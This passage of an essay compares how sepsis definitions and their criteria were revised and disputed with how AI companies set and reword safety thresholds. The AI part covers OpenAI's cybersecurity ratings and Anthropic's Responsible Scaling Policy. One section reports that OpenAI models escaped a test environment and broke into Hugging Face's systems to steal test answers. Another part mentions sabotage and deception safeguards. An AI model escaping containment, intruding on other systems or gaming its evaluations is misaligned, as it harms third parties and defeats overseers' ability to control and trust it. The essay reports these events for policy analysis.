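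Catastrophes are also too rare for us to estimate their risk by counting them. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 97%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 99.7%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help us tell the two risks apart. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year, we would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, during which neither the models nor the attackers changed.

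Controlled studies can fill some of the gap, but their results may be out of date by the time they appear, and models may behave differently during testing than in ordinary use.

### Near misses, closed trials and incident records

Companies can learn from near misses, which are much more common than catastrophes. Examples include a request for help with a weapon that filters block, a jailbreak that an outside tester reports, or an AI agent that escapes a test environment without causing lasting damage. A cluster of serious attempts would at least rule out the possibility that catastrophes are absent because nobody is trying to cause them.

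But the number of near misses depends on how closely a company monitors conversations, much as the number of raised lactate results depends on how many patients doctors test. A company that doubled its monitoring might record twice as many attempts even if the danger stayed the same. It could reduce this problem by applying a fixed rule to a random sample of conversations every month, as Rhee and colleagues did with hospital records. But the company still wouldn't know how many of the people it stopped could have built a weapon.

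Trials in a closed setting with the model's safeguards removed, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, address that question more directly. A larger version could compare groups using no AI, a filtered model and an unfiltered model. The difference between the unfiltered and no-AI groups would show what the model adds, and the filtered group would show how much of that the safeguards remove. The trial would still measure only part of the path to an attack, and paid volunteers may be less persistent than terrorists.

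For harms that are frequent and limited, such as attempted fraud, a company could copy the Saudi design. It could run a new filter silently at first, then switch it on for randomly chosen groups of users and compare the number of frauds with and without it. It should not do this for weapons, because it would have to let through requests it believed were dangerous.

Incident records can cover what happens outside the company, and the EU's reporting duties should produce more of them. They will be most useful if they include details of each incident as well as whether it was judged "serious". Researchers could sort the Kaiser patients by both the old and new definitions of shock because the hospitals had recorded blood pressure, vasopressors and lactate separately. AI thresholds will change too, as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons already has. If incident reports describe what the model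 did, which safeguards were on and how much damage followed, researchers can apply a new threshold to old incidents and check whether the danger has changed or only the definition.

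## Handling objections and rival standards

JAMA published Sepsis-3 on 23 February 2016. The same day, the Latin American Sepsis Institute explained why it had not endorsed the new definitions, in an article that ACEP Now cites. Many later critics accepted the new definition of sepsis but objected to the criteria for recognising it.

### The case for finding patients earlier

Steven Simpson, the sepsis specialist who later defended SEP-1, wrote an editorial in the journal *CHEST* opposing the new criteria, and repeated his argument on the medical blog KevinMD. The task force had looked for the signs that best predicted death or a long stay in intensive care. But doctors try to find sepsis early to prevent those outcomes. A sign that appears shortly before death predicts it very well, but by then treatment may be too late.

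Suppose a woman with a kidney infection arrives at 8 a.m. with a temperature of 38.7°C and a pulse of 110, which gives her two SIRS signs. At 2 p.m. she is breathing 24 times a minute, which gives her one qSOFA point. At 9 p.m. she becomes confused, which gives her a second. A doctor who acts on the SIRS signs has 13 more hours to treat her than one who waits for the second qSOFA point. However, many patients who look like her at 8 a.m. will recover with ordinary care.

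Simpson thought new criteria should aim at earlier recognition rather than fewer false alarms, because the consequences of wrongly diagnosing sepsis are "relatively benign". If he is right, a low cut-off makes sense. Doctors who worry more about resistant bacteria and needless fluid would set it higher.

He also wanted studies showing that new criteria improved patients' outcomes before anyone adopted them. Irene Cortés-Puch and Christiane Hartog argued in 2016 that a definition should change only when new science justifies it. The task force did have new science, which had undermined the theory that sepsis is simply too much inflammation. But that science supports the new definition better than it supports the new criteria, because SOFA dates from 1996 and measures nothing the later research discovered.

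In *On Diagnosing Sepsis*, Simpson called the task force's comparison with SIRS a straw man. Researchers had developed SOFA and LODS to grade failing organs and had already tested them as predictors of death, whereas the SIRS signs contain no information about organs. He thought the fair comparison was with the old category of severe sepsis, which also required a failing organ. In *Getting a consensus*, Machado, Assunção and colleagues (2016) made the same point on behalf of the Latin American Sepsis Institute and the Brazilian intensive care association. The objection is a good one because sepsis now means roughly what severe sepsis used to mean, so the main practical change was in how to count organ failure. Seymour and colleagues did not test the old way of counting against the new one.

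Simpson also answered the objection that climbing stairs can give a healthy person SIRS. A positive result is more likely to be correct in a group where the disease is common, and exertion doesn't explain a racing pulse in a patient lying in an emergency department. This argument is weaker on ordinary wards. Machado and colleagues cite a study in which up to 47% of ward patients had two SIRS signs at some point.

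Machado and colleagues were most worried about hospitals that already recognise sepsis late. SOFA gives no points for high lactate, and only 1 point for mild confusion or for a brief drop in blood pressure that does not require vasopressors. An infected man whose only abnormal result is a lactate of 5 scores 0. Machado and colleagues consider all three problems life-threatening, so they would say he meets the definition of sepsis but not the criteria. They recommended that hospitals use the definition to decide whom to treat, screen patients with more sensitive tools, and leave the SOFA rise to researchers. They thought stricter criteria might help direct resources to the sickest patients in hospitals where staff are already alert to sepsis.

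Carneiro, Póvoa and Gomes (2017), writing from Portugal in *Dear Sepsis-3, we are sorry to say that we don't like you*, feared that doctors would play down early infections that did not meet the new criteria. They admitted that this risk was still "purely theoretical".

### The task force's replies

Singer and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections, writing that doctors should not delay investigating or treating an infection because a patient had fewer than two qSOFA or SOFA points. In a reply to Makam and Nguyen, Seymour and Angus repeated that qSOFA was a prompt for spotting infected patients who might do badly, and that the task force had not proposed it as a standalone criterion for sepsis. They added that they had never set out to compare it with every other score.

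These answers explain what the task force intended, but a low score may still reassure a nurse looking after a dozen patients.

A letter about septic shock in the same issue of JAMA called the new definition "a step backward" because it required both low blood pressure and high lactate, when in its writers' view either had been enough before. Carneiro and colleagues describe two groups of patients this requirement leaves out. Some have low blood pressure that does not respond to fluid but a normal lactate. Others have "cryptic" shock, with a lactate of 4 or more and normal blood pressure.

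In the registry that the task force used, both groups died less often than patients who met the new criteria, so the task force could reasonably reserve the word "shock" for the patients in most danger. But about 30% of each group still died. The label can also affect treatment, because the 2026 guidelines give doctors longer to investigate a possible infection when a patient is not in shock.

### Societies that withheld support

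The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) refused to endorse Sepsis-3. One of its representatives told ACEP Now that the college had asked to take part and the task force had said no. He denied that the college was acting out of resentment and said it also disagreed with the recommendations. The two complaints are hard to separate, since emergency doctors on the task force might have argued for different criteria.

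The American College of Chest Physicians (CHEST) did not endorse the definitions either, according to Churpek, Snyder and colleagues (2017) in *Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment, Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome, and Early Warning Scores*. CHEST had been one of the two societies behind the 1991 conference. The Global Alliance for Infections in Surgery called the new definitions an important step forward but listed several concerns in *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*.

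Endorsing a definition is different from endorsing treatment guidelines, and medical societies have split over both. The Infectious Diseases Society of America helped develop the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2016 treatment guidelines but then declined to support them, according to Healio's *IDSA withholds support for international sepsis guidelines* (2017). ACEP endorsed them, and ACEP Now's *ACEP Endorses Latest Surviving Sepsis Campaign Recommendations* (2017) notes that the evidence behind them came from studies using the older definitions and that qSOFA had played no part.

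ACEP does not appear to have changed its position on Sepsis-3. In February 2026 it also declined to endorse the campaign's newest treatment guidelines, but for other reasons. ACEP (2026) objected to conflicts between the advice for adults and for children, and thought the guidelines did not fully reflect the realities of an emergency department.

### Two definitions in US hospitals

Medicare's position mattered more than any medical society's. In July 2016, three Medicare doctors announced in JAMA that SEP-1 would keep its older definitions (Pinson, 2016, *CMS responds to new sepsis-3 definition*). US hospitals have worked with two definitions ever since.

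*Sepsis Definitions* (Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart, 2017) shows the effect on one patient, a 55-year-old man weighing 138 kilograms. He has a urinary infection, a temperature of 38.6°C, a pulse of 110, a high white cell count and a lactate of 4. His blood pressure and other blood tests are normal.

| Rules | Diagnosis | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Septic shock | 4.14 litres of fluid, a repeat lactate test and a second examination |
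| 2012 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines | Severe sepsis | The same fluid and a repeat lactate test, as suggestions |
| Sepsis-3 | Infection without sepsis | Nothing, because Sepsis-3 includes no treatment rules |

Kalantari and colleagues wrongly describe two qSOFA points as the Sepsis-3 criterion for sepsis. Their conclusion still holds, since the man would probably score 0 on SOFA too. But if specialists writing about the definitions could mistake qSOFA, which is only a prompt, for the criterion, busy doctors presumably could as well.

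Kalantari and colleagues also say that most doctors would give this man antibiotics and fluid and admit him to hospital, whichever definition they used. The definitions differ most on the four litres of fluid and on what to write in his record.

The recorded diagnosis affects payment. Suppose a woman with pneumonia has two SIRS signs and a lactate of 2.5. Under SEP-1 she has severe sepsis, and the hospital must complete the required steps on time. Her SOFA score may be 0, so an insurer that uses Sepsis-3 can reply that she had only pneumonia and pay less. ACEP Now's *Sepsis-3 Definitions and Reimbursement Discussions Continue* (2019) reports that insurers had denied claims based on Sepsis-3 and that ACEP had written to them in protest. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, which had helped convene the Sepsis-3 task force, suggested wording for the letter but declined to sign it.

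The task force did not design its criteria for settling insurance claims. An insurer may like them because fewer patients qualify, which is the reason Simpson disliked them.

Two definitions can also distort comparisons between hospitals. Quality programmes often divide the number of patients who died by the number expected to die, given their diagnoses. An emergency doctor in ACEP Now's *A Marriage of Old Data and New Concepts* (2016) warned that this ratio would mislead if hospitals and the government defined shock differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government expects 25% of patients with septic shock to die, and 10% of those with sepsis alone. A hospital treats 100 patients who have low blood pressure and a normal lactate, and 20 of them die. If the hospital records shock, it has fewer deaths than the 25 expected. If it follows Sepsis-3 and records sepsis, it has twice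 the 10 expected.

Researchers face a milder version of the problem. The treatment guidelines now use the Sepsis-3 definition, but their writers still accept evidence from studies that used other definitions, according to *Is “pre-sepsis” the new sepsis?*, a 2025 review. Otherwise they would have to discard most trials from before 2016. As a result, a single recommendation may rest on trials whose patients differed noticeably.

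### Later tests of qSOFA

Churpek and colleagues compared qSOFA with SIRS and with two general warning scores, MEWS and NEWS, that many hospitals already used. MEWS and NEWS add points for abnormal vital signs, such as pulse, breathing and temperature, whether or not the patient has an infection. The study covered 30,677 patients with suspected infection in the emergency department or on the wards of one Chicago hospital between 2008 and 2016. Of these, 7,385 died or went to intensive care. The table gives each score's accuracy in predicting either outcome, with patient numbers calculated from the published percentages.

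| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more SIRS signs | 91% | 13% | About 660 | About 20,300 |
| 2 or more qSOFA points | 54% | 67% | About 3,430 | About 7,800 |
| 1 or more qSOFA points | 93% | 13% | About 520 | About 20,300 |
| 5 or more MEWS points | 59% | 70% | About 3,020 | About 7,000 |
| 8 or more NEWS points | 67% | 66% | About 2,470 | About 8,000 |

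At the recommended cut-off of 2, qSOFA missed nearly half of the patients who died or went to intensive care. It also gave later warning than SIRS. Most patients had two SIRS signs 17 hours before the outcome, but two qSOFA points only 5 hours before. Only 17% of the patients with these outcomes had reached two qSOFA points when staff first suspected an infection.

A cut-off of one qSOFA point gave almost the same results as two SIRS signs, including the 17 hours of warning, so much of the dispute between supporters of SIRS and qSOFA was about where to set the cut-off. Machado and colleagues had already objected that the cut-off of 2 was meant to predict death and serious illness, not to screen for early sepsis. Compared with qSOFA, MEWS missed fewer patients and raised fewer false alarms, while NEWS found about 950 more patients but raised about 260 more false alarms. For predicting death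 alone, the AUROCs were 0.77 for NEWS, 0.73 for MEWS, 0.69 for qSOFA and 0.65 for SIRS.

The study covered a single hospital, and doctors may decide whom to send to intensive care partly from the same vital signs. But its main finding fits with other research. A 2018 meta-analysis of 38 studies by Fernando and colleagues found that qSOFA had 61% sensitivity and 72% specificity for predicting death, compared with 88% and 26% for SIRS. Kovach, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative prognostic accuracy of sepsis scores for hospital mortality in adults*, caution that only 10 of the 38 studies identified suspected infection in the standard way.

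The full SOFA score has predicted death much better than qSOFA or SIRS, at least in intensive care. In a 2017 study of 184,875 patients in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units, Raith and colleagues found that SOFA had an AUROC of 0.75 for death in hospital, compared with 0.61 for qSOFA and 0.59 for SIRS. Kovach and colleagues found a similar gap among 3,749 intensive care patients in Seattle, with 0.82 for SOFA and 0.68 for both qSOFA and SIRS. Among their patients outside intensive care, SOFA, NEWS and qSOFA did about equally well, but only 116 of those patients died, too few to detect small differences.

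In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines recommended against using qSOFA as the only screening tool in place of SIRS, NEWS or MEWS. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) likewise recommend NEWS, its update NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA, based on moderate-certainty evidence. The campaign belongs to the same two societies that convened the 2016 task force. The Saudi trial does not contradict this advice, because it did not compare qSOFA with another score.

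Simpson was therefore right that qSOFA finds many patients too late, but the results do not show that SIRS is a good screening tool. In Chicago, SIRS flagged 87% of the patients who neither died nor went to intensive care, so it is attractive only if false alarms do little harm, as Simpson believes. Replacing qSOFA with NEWS would not settle how much harm false alarms do either, because NEWS flagged 89% of the patients in Seattle at the common cut-off of 5 points.

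The critics' larger fear, that Sepsis-3 would lead to more deaths, has not been proven. To test it, researchers would have to compare hospitals that adopted the new criteria with similar hospitals that did not. Medicare's refusal to switch may have limited any harm in the United States.

### A dispute over three words

Anyone with suitable hospital records could test qSOFA, and researchers on several continents did. Disputes over AI thresholds usually concern one model and evidence that its developer mostly does not share, and no outside body has the job of settling these disputes.

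On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The model passed all three of OpenAI's sets of tests, including 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, but OpenAI considered passing them necessary, not sufficient, for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one of its own tests of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

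OpenAI's framework mentions safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and the dispute was about whether the rating also required them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. If so, the company may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

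OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

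OpenAI's answer is hard to check because the company had no robust test or cut-off for long-range autonomy and relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Its system card also describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, but nobody can rule it out without a cut-off.

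The Midas Project's better argument is that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that announced the High rating. The sepsis task force also had to explain afterwards that readers had misunderstood qSOFA, but its explanation did not exempt a product of its own from a rule.

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and violations can lead to large fines. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The law may also have the unwelcome side effect of putting companies that write precise thresholds at greater legal risk than those that write vague ones, because it penalises companies for departing from their own frameworks.

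### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious dispute followed in July 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several safety experts said that this appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

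A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways, both of which OpenAI restated in August. The table compares them with what is publicly known about the attack.

| Wording | What the models did | What remains arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help | Exploited at least one unknown flaw and entered another company's systems on their own | Whether the flaws were severe enough, and whether the systems were numerous, hardened and critical |
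| Or "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, from only a general goal | Planned and carried out an attack to get test answers | Whether the strategy was new and the target hardened |

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading. He also conceded that "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Words like "many", "hardened" and "novel" leave as much to judgement as "adequate" fluid did in the 1992 sepsis definitions.

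When Fortune asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly but promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers. On 7 August it said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI did not explain in that statement why the attack fell short of Critical.

In the same statement, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a newer model that had taken no part in the attack. This makes its silence about the earlier models more puzzling. If the company acts whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it needs a reason to rule it out for models that had just broken into another company. It may have had good reasons, such as the models' poor results on other tests, but outsiders could not assess them.

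OpenAI did delay some of its training over Astra. By 18 August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

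### What rival standards cost, and what they reveal

Having two definitions of sepsis mostly costs money, adds paperwork and makes statistics less clear. A patient who meets only one definition usually gets similar care under either. When a hospital and an insurer dispute a diagnosis, the hospital gains from recording sepsis and the insurer gains from denying it, but both can read the patient's record.

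AI has no equivalent of the insurer. A company that interprets its own threshold leniently can keep selling its model, and the people who object are mostly small nonprofits that have to work from published documents. Competition between standards tends to favour the more lenient reading, because a stricter company may lose time and customers. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold is a partial exception, because METR had private data and could show that the two sides disagreed about a figure very close to the cut-off.

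Rival definitions can be useful when people apply them to the same case. The man with the urinary infection has septic shock under SEP-1 but no sepsis under Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 counts his lactate and SOFA does not. Doctors can then debate whether lactate should count. AI companies could similarly publish how each new model measures up against their competitors' thresholds as well as their own. If a model were High by OpenAI's wording but below Google's critical level, readers could ask which difference in wording explained the disagreement. This would work only if the companies published enough of their evidence for others to check the results.

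Time is a harder problem. Five years passed between the publication of qSOFA and the guidelines' advice against relying on it, enough time for dozens of studies. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after saying it might be Critical. Outsiders can't settle a dispute that quickly if they start debating what the threshold means only after a model has come near it. A company could publish worked examples in advance, including borderline ones, and name an outsider to rule on cases the examples don't cover.

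## Revising the threshold

The first set of sepsis definitions lasted 11 years and the second lasted 13. The third, Sepsis-3, is ten years old and has not been replaced. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

A definition that stays the same for a decade lets researchers compare new trials with old ones. It can also leave doctors using signs that specialists already distrust, as happened after the 2001 conference. An AI company's safety policy that changes every few weeks can keep up with new models, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company has learned something or wants to drop an inconvenient promise.

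### SOFA-2

Sepsis-3 relies on an organ-failure score from 1996, and intensive care has changed since then. Doctors now often support failing lungs with high-flow oxygen through the nose, which few hospitals offered in the 1990s. The score gives 2 points for a low dose of dopamine, a drug that doctors now use much less, and 3 for even a small dose of noradrenaline.

*Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) describes how 60 experts produced a replacement, SOFA-2. The experts first defined failure for each organ system, then looked for signs that doctors could measure. They used Delphi rounds and reviews of earlier studies to grade severity from 0 to 4. Finally, they used the records of 3.34 million patients to check how many fell into each grade and how well the grades predicted death in intensive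 care.

The experts kept the six organ systems and the basic signs for each, but changed some cut-offs and updated the lists of drugs and devices. They wrote explicit scoring rules, so two people scoring the same patient should agree more often. They also added substitutes for laboratory results that are missing, as they often were in the records behind Sepsis-3.

SOFA-2 has no score for the gut or the immune system, because there was too little data and the signs tested were not valid enough. The missing immune score is a particular problem for sepsis, because SOFA-2 still does not measure the faulty response to infection that defines it.

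If hospitals use SOFA-2 to diagnose sepsis, some patients will gain or lose the diagnosis even though the definition hasn't changed. The pneumonia patient described earlier had an oxygen ratio of 267, which scored 2 points and was enough for a sepsis diagnosis. If a revised score gave 2 points only below 225 and 1 point between 225 and 300, the same patient would score 1 and no longer be diagnosed with sepsis. Another patient might gain a point for needing high-flow oxygen.

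Moreno and colleagues tested the score on intensive care patients in general, so their results don't show that a rise of 2 points is still the right cut-off for someone with an infection on an ordinary ward. To find out, researchers would have to score the same infected patients with both versions and follow those whose diagnosis changes.

### The Phoenix criteria for children

Doctors who treat children kept using a 2005 version of the SIRS criteria for eight years after Sepsis-3 abandoned SIRS for adults. In January 2024 a task force of the Society of Critical Care Medicine replaced it with the Phoenix criteria. A child with a suspected infection now has sepsis if they score at least 2 points on a scale that covers the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and nervous system. If at least one of those points is for circulation, the child has septic shock.

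The score is based on records of more than 3 million hospital visits in the United States, Colombia, Bangladesh, China and Kenya. Among children who met the new criteria for sepsis, 7.1% died in the better-resourced hospitals and 28.5% in the others. The same cut-off can therefore correspond to very different risks, depending on where the patient is treated.

The researchers considered eight organ systems, but four of them predicted death about as well as all eight. The final score uses only those four, which makes it quicker to use but leaves out the kidneys and liver. As a result, a patient with an infection and failing kidneys, but no other organ problems, could meet the definition of sepsis at 18 but not at 17. The task force warned that doctors should still take the failure of an unscored organ seriously.

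### Eight questions for a new definition

In 2017 Jenny Doust and colleagues published a checklist in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for groups that want to change the definition of a disease. They were worried about overdiagnosis, because expert panels had often widened definitions without estimating how many more people would be diagnosed or whether the diagnosis would help them.

Suppose a panel lowers the blood sugar cut-off for diabetes and 100,000 more people qualify. They will be the mildest cases, so they have the least to gain from treatment, but all of them will have extra tests and some will have side effects from drugs. The checklist asks the panel to work this out first:

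1. How does the new definition differ from the old one?
2. How will the number of people with the disease change?
3. What prompted the change?
4. Does the new definition predict important outcomes better than the old one?
5. How consistently and accurately can doctors apply it?
6. What extra benefit will patients get?
7. What extra harm will they suffer?
8. Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

The same questions apply to an AI company's policy, with models in place of patients. Sepsis-3 and version 3.0 of the RSP mostly narrowed what counts, so the concern is about cases that no longer qualify rather than cases newly included. Narrowing may spare the excluded patients or models needless precautions, or it may remove precautions they needed.

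### Nine versions of the RSP

Anthropic keeps a list of changes at the end of its policy. Version 3.4 was still the current one in early November 2026.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
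| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security rules no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, may request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
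| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer employees guaranteed the full risk reports |

Version 2.0 followed a year in which Anthropic had not quite followed its own rules. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It had also promised a safety margin, so that its tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computation became dangerous, but in one area the tests were not designed to establish that margin.

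Anthropic dropped the figure of six from the new version because it did not think anyone could predict the right margin with confidence. It also lengthened the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but a model can improve a good deal in three extra months.

Looser wording did not always make the policy more lenient. Version 2.0 replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the model in 2025.

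The change in version 2.2 is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated spies working inside the company for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders from the standard, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under it. The company reasoned that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This may be right, but a company that had found it could not stop such insiders in time might have made the same change, and outsiders cannot rule that out from the published explanation.

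### What version 3.0 changed

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. The table follows Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's comparison for GovAI, whose blog posts represent their authors' views.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied promise to pause | Promise removed |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
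| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level of capability only |
| First AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's job | Fitting two years of AI progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
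| Sabotage by an AI system | No separate category | Added |
| Public information | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such general commitment, but in it Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

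In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

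Neither promise covers what may be the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing, which leaves the decision to the company.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also press the US government to regulate.

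Still, the company now follows the weaker rule unless special conditions apply. Under the old policy, it had to follow the strict rule unless it invoked an exception, and it might have had to defend that choice publicly.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was the "zone of ambiguity", in which the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped they would step in when models reached dangerous levels, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

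The third was that no company could achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest security level it defined, against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Ambiguity is a poor reason to require less, and Anthropic itself had responded to it by adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The third reason is better, because promising safeguards that nobody can build doesn't protect anyone. It supports dropping those safeguards but not the commitment to pause, since a company can always pause, even when it can't build the safeguards it would need to continue.

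Anthropic answers that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This argument depends on Anthropic having a good influence while it continues to develop AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, which is some evidence that it does. But companies that copied a strict policy may also copy its relaxation, as Williams and Freund feared.

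They also describe a bad incentive in the old rules. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The same problem arises whenever a diagnosis has burdensome consequences. Separating the diagnosis from the response makes it easier to diagnose honestly, but the diagnosis then matters less.

### Did Anthropic drop the promise when it began to bind?

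Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm, then withdrew it when keeping it might have required a sacrifice. The timing gives them some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

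However, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all new models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. So it was already doing much of what the old rule might soon have required, and it kept every safeguard then in use. The critics' charge is stronger for the safeguards that later models would have needed, such as security against attacks by states.

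Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. They thought the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the third option. They had never thought a pause likely, and they valued the new reports, especially those on unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

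They also pointed out that the reports cannot replace a pause. Pausing would have required a sacrifice, which would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

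In late November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily held back some of its work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

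These delays weaken both sides' arguments. They count against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a promise. They also show that a company can stop some work for weeks in a close race, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants legislation that includes speed limits, so that careful companies don't have to slow down alone. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its own delays at any time.

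### Rewording the AI research threshold

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of its policy defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, which is harder to double because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily advance the field twice as fast.

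Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the normal pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. On this scale, METR's figure of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold (9 to the power of 1.97).

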